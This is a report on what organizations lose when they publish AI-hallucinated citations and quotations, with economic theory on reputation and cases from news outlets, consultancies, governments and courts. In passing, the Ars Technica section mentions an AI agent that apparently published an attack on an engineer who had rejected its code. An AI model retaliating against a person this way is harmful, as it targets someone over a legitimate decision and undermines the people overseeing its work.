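# What Organizations Lose When They Publish AI Errors Under Their Own Name

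## What it means for an AI error to carry an organization's name

Since 2023, newspapers, consultancies, government bodies and law firms have published false statements produced by AI systems, including made-up studies and quotations. In this report, an AI error is a false statement, source or quotation that an AI system produced and an organization published as its own. If a newspaper prints something a chatbot invented, for example, readers will hold the newspaper responsible. The definition excludes cases where a chatbot misquotes a newspaper to someone who asks about the news, because the newspaper has published nothing false.

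Most AI errors begin as hallucinations, which are fluent AI outputs with no basis in fact. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar tools, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Because references to scientific papers follow a regular format (surnames, year, title, journal), a model can easily produce one that looks right even though no such paper exists. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation because nobody intended or believed them. Shao suspects that their confident tone makes them persuasive, but notes that researchers have yet to test this properly.

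### Why a name matters when readers cannot check

A buyer can judge a shirt in the shop and a restaurant after the meal. Other goods stay hard to judge even after use, because the buyer lacks the expertise or because checking isn't worth the trouble. Economists call these credence goods, and they include much of what newspapers and consultancies sell. The reader of a news story was not at the interview, so they can't easily check what was said. A ministry that commissions a health report often lacks staff who could write one, so it will also struggle to tell whether the report is right.

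Even where checking is easy, few people do it. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged a month of readers' clicks on the references in English Wikipedia and found about one click for every 300 page views. Checking a footnote in a PDF takes more effort. People rely on names instead. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, respondents asked where they would check a doubtful claim most often named a news source they trust, although 62% did not think of publishers first. The Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* describes trust as an "institutional economiser", which spares people the work of verifying things themselves. It draws on interviews with 100 people in four countries who had little trust in news. Many of them also relied on what they knew of a brand, which was often little and often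 negative.

Reputation is what outsiders believe about the quality of work they cannot easily check. The economist Carl Shapiro (1980) pointed out in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* that the idea makes sense only where information is imperfect, because buyers who could see quality before paying would not need to consult a firm's past. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, the economist Benjamin Klein explains that a trusted name serves as collateral, since customers pay more for it and the firm loses that extra income if its work turns out badly. Klein contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which abolished brand names after 1917. Buyers there could not tell which factory had made a bad product and so could not punish it, which gave every factory a reason to let quality slip.

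Whether an AI error changes what outsiders believe depends on who finds it and when. Verification means checking AI output against sources before publication. For a citation, the minimum is to check that the cited work exists. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, treat this as the only way at present to tell whether a citation is hallucinated, since the tools do not report a confidence level. Disclosure is an organization's own statement that it used AI, made before anyone else reveals it. Exposure occurs when someone outside the organization reveals its AI use or an AI error. An editor's note that follows a reader's complaint is a response to exposure, even if it is frank.

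An organization can be exposed for how it produces its articles, whether or not they contain errors. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reported on a writer who appeared to be using AI heavily and was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site.

### How far the loss can travel

Reputational spillover is a loss of trust that extends beyond the faulty item. It can affect trust in the organization's other work, in similar organizations, or in other uses of AI, and one incident may affect any of these without affecting the others.

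An error published under an organization's name most readily casts doubt on the organization's other work. Someone who trusted a firm's reports now knows that one of them went out unchecked, and the same people probably produced the rest in the same way. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, lists four reports with fake footnotes from one firm between 2024 and 2026. After the second or third, a client has reason to check the footnotes in the firm's later reports. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They warn that this may damage the conferences' credibility, though they did not measure anyone's trust. Researchers who do measure it distinguish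 story trust, which is belief in one item, from outlet trust, which is belief in the organization that published it, and a reader can lose story trust without losing outlet trust.

Organizations that did nothing wrong can also lose trust. When outsiders cannot tell the members of a group apart, the members share a collective reputation, and any one of them can damage what the others have built. For example, Scroll.in reports that the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, rewrote its terms for bidders after the consultancy Deloitte gave it a report with fake citations. All bidders, including Deloitte's competitors, must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning".

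Finally, people may draw a conclusion about AI rather than about the publisher. Algorithmic transference is psychologists' term for the tendency to generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. A newspaper that uses AI only to transcribe interviews could then lose trust because a different newspaper used a chatbot to write a book list.

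An error that makes readers doubt an organization's other work harms the organization much more than one that makes them doubt its competitors or AI in general, and so gives it a stronger reason to check.

### Four routes into print

An employee may use AI on a draft and leave in something the AI made up. The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of cases in the trade publication Press Gazette. An organization has the most control over errors that arise this way, because it sets the writer's rules and can ask to see the notes.

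An organization cannot disclose an outside contributor's use of AI if it does not know about it. A freelancer may use AI without telling the editor, or may write under a fake identity. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author, and Tobitt reports that nothing seemed wrong until an invoice arrived under another name.

Work bought from a supplier puts both the supplier's and the buyer's names at risk, as with Deloitte's 526-page report for Newfoundland and Labrador. Klein's Econlib article describes an older parallel from the car industry. When defective Firestone tires on Ford Explorers led to a recall in 2000, the tire maker's parent lost nearly 40% of its stock-market value relative to the market, and Ford, which had only fitted the tires, eventually lost about 18%. Klein connects Ford's fall to news that the company had known of possible tire failures for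 more than a year. On that reading, investors punished Ford as much for failing to act on what it knew as for its choice of supplier.

Finally, an organization may let an AI feature publish without human review, as Air Canada did with a chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares. Automation can also be partial. Arana (2026) recounts in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that The Daily Beast tried AI on its 150-word news summaries with safeguards in place, and an error still got through.

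In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should make no exception for software. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and Schneier sees no reason to excuse one that used AI. Readers may be more or less forgiving than Schneier, which is an empirical question.

### How AI errors differ from ordinary slips

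Published work contained many mistakes before AI. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. About half of those errors were major, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. Invented references are rare by comparison. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and put the rate in a large archive of biomedical journal articles at 0.27% in August 2025. Judged by frequency alone, AI errors would hardly deserve separate treatment.

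AI errors differ from human ones partly in how well they read. A human slip often leaves a trace, such as a misspelt name or a date that does not fit. A researcher told Nature (2026) that a hallucinated reference "looks real to a human being". İlter (2026) explains part of the reason in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. Of 13 fabricated references that İlter confirmed in 50 survey papers, nine were "chimeric", the paper's term for references that join pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One cited a real method called REPE under a new title, with the wrong authors, a different conference and a well-formed identifier to match.

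Ordinary editing does little to catch AI errors, because an editor working on the prose finds nothing to fix. Steven Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *I wrote The Future of Truth* that 26 faulty quotations in his book survived five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Retraction Watch (2026) describes a case in which an author, the peer reviewers and the journal all missed fake references that a librarian later found.

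AI errors also tend to cluster in the same document, at least in the cases that become public. According to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated, only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report were accurate. Resnik and Hosseini mention a medical journal article in which 12 of the 14 references were invented. In İlter's sample, 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers.

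In contrast, the largest study, by Zhao and colleagues, found that a few reckless authors did not account for most of the problem. The share of papers in which at least half of the references matched no known work barely changed in three of their four archives and rose by two percentage points in the fourth. The share in which up to a tenth of references had this problem rose by between 1.4 and 7.4 points. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a report with 40 bad footnotes tends to be investigated and make the news, while a report with one usually goes unnoticed. Public scandals are therefore unrepresentative of most AI errors.

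For reputation, the most important difference is that an invented citation is easy to prove false. A critic with no standing in the field can show that a source does not exist by searching for it, whereas showing that an author misread a source requires reading both texts and winning an argument about what they mean. Zhao and colleagues write, "A cited reference exists or it does not." Chimeras are a little harder to expose. Two of İlter's nine carried the correct identifier of the real work they distorted, so a quick click would have seemed to confirm them, and only comparing titles and authors revealed the error. Invented quotations are harder to check for outsiders, who may have to ask the person quoted.

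### How anyone knows that AI was involved

Proving a statement false does not prove that an AI produced it. Three kinds of evidence come up in these cases, and some are much stronger than others.

An admission is the strongest evidence of an AI error, because the organization can check its own drafts and question its staff. Scroll.in reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has conceded that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. The New York Times said in its correction, as quoted by Willison, that the Poilievre remark "was in fact an A.I.-generated summary". But an admission covers only what the organization has found out and is willing to say.

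Without one, people infer AI from the invented sources themselves. Resnik and Hosseini hypothesize that human researchers rarely make up citations, and they know of no reports that any have. The timing supports their hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references matching no known work stayed roughly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then climbed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in the Lancet that found a similar rise, from one biomedical paper in 2,828 containing a fabricated reference in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. This is good evidence about the literature as a whole but weaker evidence about any single footnote, and Zhao and colleagues say that their estimate does not classify individual references. One specialist also told Nature that human and machine errors can overlap.

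Detection software gives the weakest evidence when used alone. One type checks citations against databases and can report its own failures as fabrications. The first version of İlter's paper reported that 17% of citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter checked the authors' source files and found a rate of 0.14%. The software had garbled real references while reading them from PDFs, and it had extracted nothing from 16 papers, three of which contained nine of the 13 actual fakes. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested AI models on questions about orthodontics and found that counting failed lookups as missing sources raised the apparent rate from 74.2% to 89.8%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked computing-education papers and found 464 suspicious references, of which 30 remained after people examined them by hand.

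A citation checker at least produces a list that a person can go through. AI-writing detectors guess from the style of a passage whether a machine wrote it, and there is no record to check the guess against. A nonexistent paper in a footnote is a mistake whoever wrote the footnote, but when a detector flags an accurate article, the organization that published it may have no way to clear itself.

### Whether the threat is enough

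One side of the dispute holds that an organization ought to check before it publishes, because an invented source is easy to expose and a good name is valuable. Klein's argument in Econlib supports this view. He argues that the more valuable a company's name is, the more likely the company is to take precautions over quality.

The opposing argument starts from the delay between publishing an error and losing reputation for it. Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality with a lag. His earlier paper adds that the problem grows when buyers are slow to notice a fault or may never notice it. AI errors fit both accounts. Anyone can catch an invented citation, but hardly anyone looks. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated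 references were still there after peer review. Organizations would have to spend time checking every document, even though errors are exposed in only some of them.

Another objection is that some publishers have no reputation to lose. Invented "experts" from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, keep appearing on one news site. The group's Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt that outlets can lose their reputations by publishing cheap AI content, "assuming they care about reputation at all". For organizations that do care, the dispute is over whether fear of that loss is enough to make them check the content.

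## What happened when publishers, consultancies and agencies printed AI errors

Similar AI errors have had very different consequences for the organizations that published them. In 2026 the New York Times and the technology site Ars Technica each printed quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real person. The Times corrected a paragraph, while Ars Technica withdrew the whole article and fired the reporter.

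The evidence that AI was involved also varies. Some organizations or writers have admitted it, others have left outsiders to infer it, and a few dispute their critics' claims.

### News publishers before 2026

The technology site CNET started publishing personal-finance explainers written by an AI system in November 2022. The byline read "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click it to learn about the AI. The news site Futurism drew attention to the practice in January 2023 and then found elementary mistakes, including one about compound interest. CNET admitted the errors, reviewed all 77 articles, corrected 41 of them and paused the project.

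Later that year, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, deleted the reviews and dropped the supplier, AdVon Commerce. The company said AdVon had assured it that humans wrote the text. The named reviewers were certainly fake, but whether AI wrote the reviews is still disputed.

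In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited the fake titles to real novelists, such as Isabel Allende. The newspaper had taken the supplement from King Features, a syndication company, and nobody in its newsroom had checked it. Readers noticed within days. The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and failing to check its output. The Sun-Times told readers that its newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement, and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. The list also embarrassed the Philadelphia Inquirer, which had printed it too and, like the Sun-Times, had never hired Buscaglia.

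A freelancer can also invent an identity. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider published articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist. Wired's article was about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft. Tobitt writes that Wired discovered the deception when the name on an invoice did not match. Both publishers removed the articles. AI authorship is an inference here, because the publishers had no identifiable writer to question.

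The Mississippi Free Press found its fake columnist in the same way in April 2026, after running a column about the gig economy. According to an earlier version of Tobitt's list, Press Gazette's *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), opinion editor Kevin Edwards tried the social media links in the author's email signature and found that every one was dead or had never existed. The author's portrait was AI-generated. Another editor had already recognized the same writer as fake before publishing anything. Edwards told readers that "the mistake was mine" and replaced the column with a note.

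Editors sometimes catch these writers in time. In *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, Nuñez (2026) interviewed Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto. After receiving a suspicious pitch, Hune-Brown looked into the freelancer behind it, who had been placing fake stories in major newsrooms. The editors who had already bought those stories either had not looked into the freelancer or had not done so thoroughly enough.

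### Invented quotations in 2026

The New York Times published the false quotation on 14 April 2026. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* identifies the author as Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the newspaper's Canada bureau chief. She had used an AI tool, which presented its own summary of Poilievre's views as a direct quotation. In the invented quotation, Poilievre called members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and demanded that they resign that night and stand for election again. The newspaper replaced it with a real remark from a different speech, in which he proposed that voters should be able to petition to remove them. Even an accurate summary should not have appeared in quotation marks, and this one also made his demand harsher than it was.

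A reader named Iris seems to have spotted the problem the next day. She replied to the reporter's Bluesky post about the story, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, which reposts an article from the Canadian magazine The Walrus. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after her reply. In the editors' note, which Willison reproduces, the newspaper admitted the use of AI and faulted the reporter for not checking the tool's output.

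The Times had nothing to add when the Columbia Journalism Review asked about the note. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper then emailed its freelancers to remind them not to submit AI-generated material, although a staff member had made the mistake. A spokesperson said the email was unrelated to recent events.

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article with invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The agent had then apparently published an attack on him. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him. Ars Technica took the article down after two days. In the site's *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious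 failure of our standards". He added that a review of recent work had found no further problems. 404 Media quotes him apologizing to readers and saying that the site had also apologized to Shambaugh.

The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, covered AI for the site. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes his explanation that he was working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* confirms that he lost his job. The article's co-author, Kyle Orland, said that to the best of his knowledge he had always followed the site's rule against publishing AI-generated material.

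In March 2026 the publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, over invented quotations. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reports that NRC, which also belongs to Mediahuis, investigated the 53 pieces he had written as Mediahuis's fellow for journalism and society since October 2025 and found fake quotations in 15 of them. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, puts the number of quotations in the dozens. Vandermeersch admitted that he had asked ChatGPT and other tools for summaries, which included remarks that prominent journalists had never made. In Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends former Irish boss Peter Vandermeersch*, he calls it "precisely the mistake I have repeatedly warned colleagues about".

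In all three cases, a journalist asked an AI tool for a summary or an extract and mistook the output for someone's exact words. The punishments may have differed partly because of the number of false quotations, or because of who was misquoted. Shambaugh was an engineer who complained at once, while Poilievre is a party leader whom newspapers paraphrase every day. Both explanations are guesses, because the newspapers have not explained their reasoning.

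The Sacramento Bee's owner, McClatchy, has an AI tool that rewrites finished articles for different audiences. In spring 2026 the tool rewrote a story about sexual assault allegations against a politician, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. CJR reports that the journalists behind the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. After someone noticed it, the newspaper removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against company policy. McClatchy disputes this account. An executive said an editor changed the article because it was unclear which anonymous witness a statement came from.

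In the most recent newsroom case, from the autumn of 2026, the Washington Sun replaced at least one article entirely with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026). Some publishers have removed articles over AI use alone. Tobitt mentions that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which Crikey's policy forbids.

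### Consultancies

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report on the welfare system for the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. The report cost AU$440,000, or about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a constitutional lawyer. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was far from her field. He said it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

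Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August. Deloitte's report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In early October the department posted a corrected version dated 26 September. It disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, in preparing the report, which the original had not mentioned. By then the errors were public, and the department had been relying on the original for about three months.

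*Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the note in the corrected version. Deloitte wrote there that it had fixed the citations and the summary of a court case, and that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". It agreed to refund the last installment of its fee. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, wanted the full amount back. Deloitte has admitted using AI and admitted errors, but it did not say outright in these statements that AI caused the errors, though that is a safe inference given what they were.

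In November 2025 a second Deloitte report turned out to have the same fault. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid just under $1.6 million for the report, which gave advice on the province's health workforce, and published it that May. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers, some attributed to real researchers who said they had never worked together. One nonexistent paper listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with.

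Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the report and had only been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. But according to the Independent, the report had used invented papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. A recommendation may be right even if the study cited for it doesn't exist, but the client was paying for evidence, and without the false citation Deloitte would need another reason to believe the conclusion. Two days after the Independent's article, the uncorrected report was still on the government's website. The province later rewrote its bidding terms, as already described.

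KPMG's case is different because it involved no client. In October 2025, KPMG's international arm published *Total Experience*, a free report on how companies use agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, examined the report and published the results in June 2026. Each scandal GPTZero uncovers advertises its product, and its *Chasing the Hallucinations* ends by inviting readers to try the tool.

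Only five of the 45 citations were found to be accurate, but most of the sources probably existed. Another 28 citations had altered titles or other false details but could still be matched to something real, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero itself classified only 16 citations as hallucinations and marked 12 as "unsure". It also concedes that consultancies use a short citation style that makes sources hard to match, and that its tool flags anything it cannot find online.

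KPMG's claims about its sources were the more serious problem. GPTZero compared 33 of the citations with their likely sources and found that 14 of the sources did not support the claim at all. In one case study, KPMG described AI agents that a Japanese railway was using to recommend trips, but the source was a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. In another, KPMG credited an Austrian electricity company with technology that belonged to a Swedish startup the company had invested in.

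Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* notes that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings. The Swiss bank UBS told the newspaper that KPMG's description of its AI was "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called the passage about its AI "not accurate". According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also rejected KPMG's descriptions of them. A reader could discover these errors without detection software by asking the organizations concerned.

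The claim that AI caused the errors is still an inference. GPTZero argues that a human would not paraphrase titles so consistently or mistake a topic for an author. It suspects that someone asked an AI tool for examples of agentic AI and that the tool supplied them regardless of whether they were real. *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, describes the system used and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. KPMG withdrew the report, began a review and said that it takes accuracy seriously. By the time of the withdrawal, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated KPMG's claims, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Google's Gemini citing the report in their answers.

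### Governments and courts

South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026, after the cabinet approved it. The news outlet News24 discovered that some of the academic sources were "completely fictitious", as quoted by ITWeb (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at at least 10% of the academic references. The department investigated and confirmed the problem, according to the African News Agency (2026), and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him calling AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". This is close to an admission, although the wording suggests that he had to infer what his officials had done. The department had invited public comment until 10 June, and the formal notice of withdrawal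 is dated 12 June.

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has not responded to evidence of false citations in its grant notices. In June 2026 it began requiring recipients of its teenage pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how one's body works. Its notices cited seven articles on body literacy. Two county governments and several health and education groups sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up each citation. HealthDay (2026) reports that two of the articles appeared to be invented and that three others were not in the journals named. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs found articles similar to those three, by the same writers, in other journals. These did not support the department's argument, and one was about sexually transmitted infections among adults.

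On 19 August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the policy and called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The department did not answer a request for comment from the Washington Post, so the use of AI remains an inference, though the judge's remark supports it. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted only part of what the plaintiffs wanted, and the case continues. The false citations were just one reason for the ruling, which found that the department had not offered enough evidence for its policy. But Crosscheck points out that they mattered because the invented studies supplied evidence the department needed and did not have. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for programs with proven results, and HHS itself had noted that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy.

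HHS had a similar incident in May 2025, when the Washington Post found that a report on children's health, led by the department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited several studies that did not exist. The second incident, a year later, suggests that one public embarrassment is not enough to make an agency check its footnotes.

Courts have dealt with AI errors for longer than anyone else, and they can punish them directly. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers at the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman filed a brief citing invented court decisions that one of them had obtained from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the judge. Levidow's lawyers eventually admitted what had happened and apologized, and the judge fined them and the firm $5,000. He made clear that he was punishing them largely for standing by the decisions after the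 court questioned whether they existed.

An expert witness caused a similar problem for Minnesota's attorney general, who was defending a state law against election deepfakes. The office had hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, and his declaration cited academic articles that AI had made up. The plaintiffs noticed, and Judge Laura Provinzino threw out the declaration in January 2025. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* quotes her observation that Hancock had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, an entry in a list of such cases, notes her view that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI. An appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026.

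### What the cases have in common

| Organization | What was false | Who found it | Role of AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET (2023) | Facts in finance explainers | Futurism | Admitted | 41 corrections, project paused |
| Sports Illustrated (2023) | Authors of product reviews | Futurism | Disputed for the text | Reviews deleted, supplier dropped |
| Levidow, Levidow & Oberman (2023) | Court decisions in a brief | Opposing lawyers | Admitted | $5,000 fine |
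| Minnesota attorney general (2025) | Articles in an expert's declaration | Opposing side | Admitted | Declaration thrown out |
| Chicago Sun-Times (2025) | Ten recommended books | Readers | Admitted by the freelancer | Freelancer dropped |
| Wired and Business Insider (2025) | A freelancer's identity and stories | Wired, from an invoice | Inferred | Articles removed |
| Deloitte Australia (2025) | Papers, a book, a court quotation | An academic | Use admitted, cause inferred | Late disclosure, partial refund |
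| Deloitte Canada (2025) | Academic papers | A local news outlet | Admitted for some citations | Corrections promised, new bidding terms |
| Ars Technica (2026) | Quotations | The man misquoted | Admitted | Retraction, reporter fired |
| Mediahuis (2026) | Quotations in 15 pieces | NRC | Admitted | Author suspended |
| New York Times (2026) | A quotation | A reader | Admitted | Correction after 16 days |
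| South Africa (2026) | Academic sources | News24 | Conceded as most plausible | Draft policy withdrawn |
| KPMG (2026) | Case studies and citation details | GPTZero | Inferred | Report withdrawn |
| HHS (2026) | Health studies | Opposing lawyers | Inferred, no comment | Policy blocked for now |

Outsiders found the errors in 12 of these 14 cases. The exceptions are Wired, which was alerted by an invoice, and Mediahuis, where one of the company's own newspapers investigated. Most of the people who found errors had a particular reason to look. Shambaugh knew what he had said, Rudge knew his colleague's work, the lawyers wanted to win, and GPTZero wanted to sell its software. An ordinary reader caught the mistake in the New York Times, but that article had a very large audience. An error in a report with few readers and no opponents may go unnoticed.

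The delays support the same conclusion. Ars Technica's quotations lasted two days, and South Africa's sources lasted 16. Deloitte's Australian report went about seven weeks before a newspaper exposed it, and its Canadian report went about six months. KPMG's report lasted more than seven months. The consultancies had been paid, or had got their publicity, long before anyone checked. Shapiro's model of reputation treats this lag as a weakness.

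Hardly any of the organizations disclosed their use of AI before someone else revealed it. CNET did, but where few readers would look, and its errors still caused a scandal. The cases therefore offer almost no evidence about what happens when an organization openly discloses its AI use and then makes a mistake, so that evidence has to come from experiments on blame.

News outlets and consultancies also respond differently once the error is public. Ars Technica apologized without reservation, and both it and the New York Times told readers that an AI tool had produced the quotations. Deloitte conceded faulty citations in two countries and insisted both times that its findings were unaffected. This may be because quotations are part of what a news outlet sells, so an editor cannot say that the article is fine apart from them, while a consultancy sells advice and can treat the citations as separate.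 The consultancy's defense works only if someone at the firm had good grounds for the advice, and clients usually can't tell whether anyone did.

Publishers fired or suspended individual journalists, while none of the consultancies publicly named a person responsible. Naming someone might help a newspaper protect its reputation, because readers can then treat the error as one employee's failure. It does less to explain why nobody else caught the error. Ars Technica's story had a second author, and the Sacramento Bee's reporters had reviewed the AI version of their story.

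### Errors that nobody found

Every list of AI errors leaves out the ones nobody discovered. An error appears in the table only if someone checked the statement, suspected AI and made the problem public, and a journalist or the keeper of a list then noticed. Tobitt asks readers to email Press Gazette about anything it has missed, which is a sensible way to build a list, but the result can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

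The Sacramento Bee deleted its faulty sentence, and without CJR's article, later readers would have had no sign that anything had been wrong. Larger numbers of errors may go unnoticed in work that no one examines as a whole. It took an investigation of all 53 pieces Vandermeersch wrote over about five months to establish that 15 contained fake quotations.

Incident lists also change as older cases are added. The AI Incident Database dates the KPMG incident to 28 October 2025, when the report came out, but created the entry on 30 June 2026. Anyone who counted 2025 incidents at the end of that year would have missed it. For the same reason, the small number of known cases from the second half of 2026 is weak evidence that organizations have become more careful.

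Consultancies may seem to have had a run of scandals partly because GPTZero has been looking for them. It found the KPMG report through an automated search for documents with suspicious citations, as part of a series that also covers Deloitte, Ernst & Young and Accenture. GPTZero does not say how many reports it searched and found clean, so nobody can tell whether large consultancies make more AI errors than small ones or merely attract more attention.

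Journalists also prefer to cover some errors over others. An error makes a better headline when it comes from an AI reporter, an expert on misinformation, a government drafting an AI policy or a consultancy promoting AI, or from Rosenbaum, whose book with the faulty quotations was called *The Future of Truth*. These cases show that knowing about hallucinations is not enough to avoid publishing them. But they cannot show whether experts make such mistakes more or less often than other people, because a dull error by an unknown author would have attracted much less coverage.

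The same bias affects how severe the consequences look. A firing or a refund makes news and alerts people who would never have read the original document to the error, whereas a quiet correction rarely does. The table therefore probably overstates the consequences of a typical AI error, even among those that someone finds. An organization deciding whether to check its footnotes would also want to know how likely an error is to be exposed, which requires counting the errors that nobody noticed. The only way to do that is to check a random sample of published documents, including those that nobody has complained about.

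## The view that fear for its name will make an organization check

Economists worked out the argument for this view long before language models existed. Suppose a consultancy can skip the checks on a report and still charge its full fee, because the client can't tell the difference on delivery. The consultancy saves money once, but if the client later discovers invented sources and hires someone else, the consultancy loses the profit on every future report for that client. As long as that profit is worth more than the saving, the consultancy has a selfish reason to check.

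### Why future customers keep quality up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, set out when this reasoning holds. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise about quality, and that managers cared only about wealth, placing "no value on honesty per se". Customers could punish a bad firm only by leaving, but they would all leave at once because they told each other what they had received.

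Even this did not guarantee good work. If competition pushes the price down to what good work costs, a firm earns nothing extra on its next sale, so it has nothing to lose by cheating on this one. Klein and Leffler concluded that firms maintain quality only if customers pay a premium and the future income from it is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. With interest at 5% per period, cheating would have to earn more than 21 times an honest period's profit to be worthwhile.

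Shapiro (1983) came to a similar conclusion in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. In the working-paper version, the necessary premium equals the interest rate multiplied by what the firm would save by cutting quality. Suppose a properly checked report costs $100,000 to produce, an unchecked one costs $60,000, and the interest rate between one report and the next is 10%. The premium is 10% of the $40,000 saving, so the report sells for $104,000. If the firm skips the checks, it earns $44,000 once. If it does them, it earns $4,000 on this report and on every later one, which is also worth $44,000 today. At any higher price, the firm does better by checking.

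The premium must be much larger if customers often miss faults. If they notice bad work only one time in ten, the premium in Shapiro's formula rises from $4,000 to $40,000. When errors are easier to find, a smaller profit margin is enough to keep a firm careful.

"Cheating" in this theory doesn't require intent, so the word can apply to an AI error even though nobody at Deloitte set out to invent a source. A firm can cheat in this sense by skimping on anything the customer can't see, including checking.

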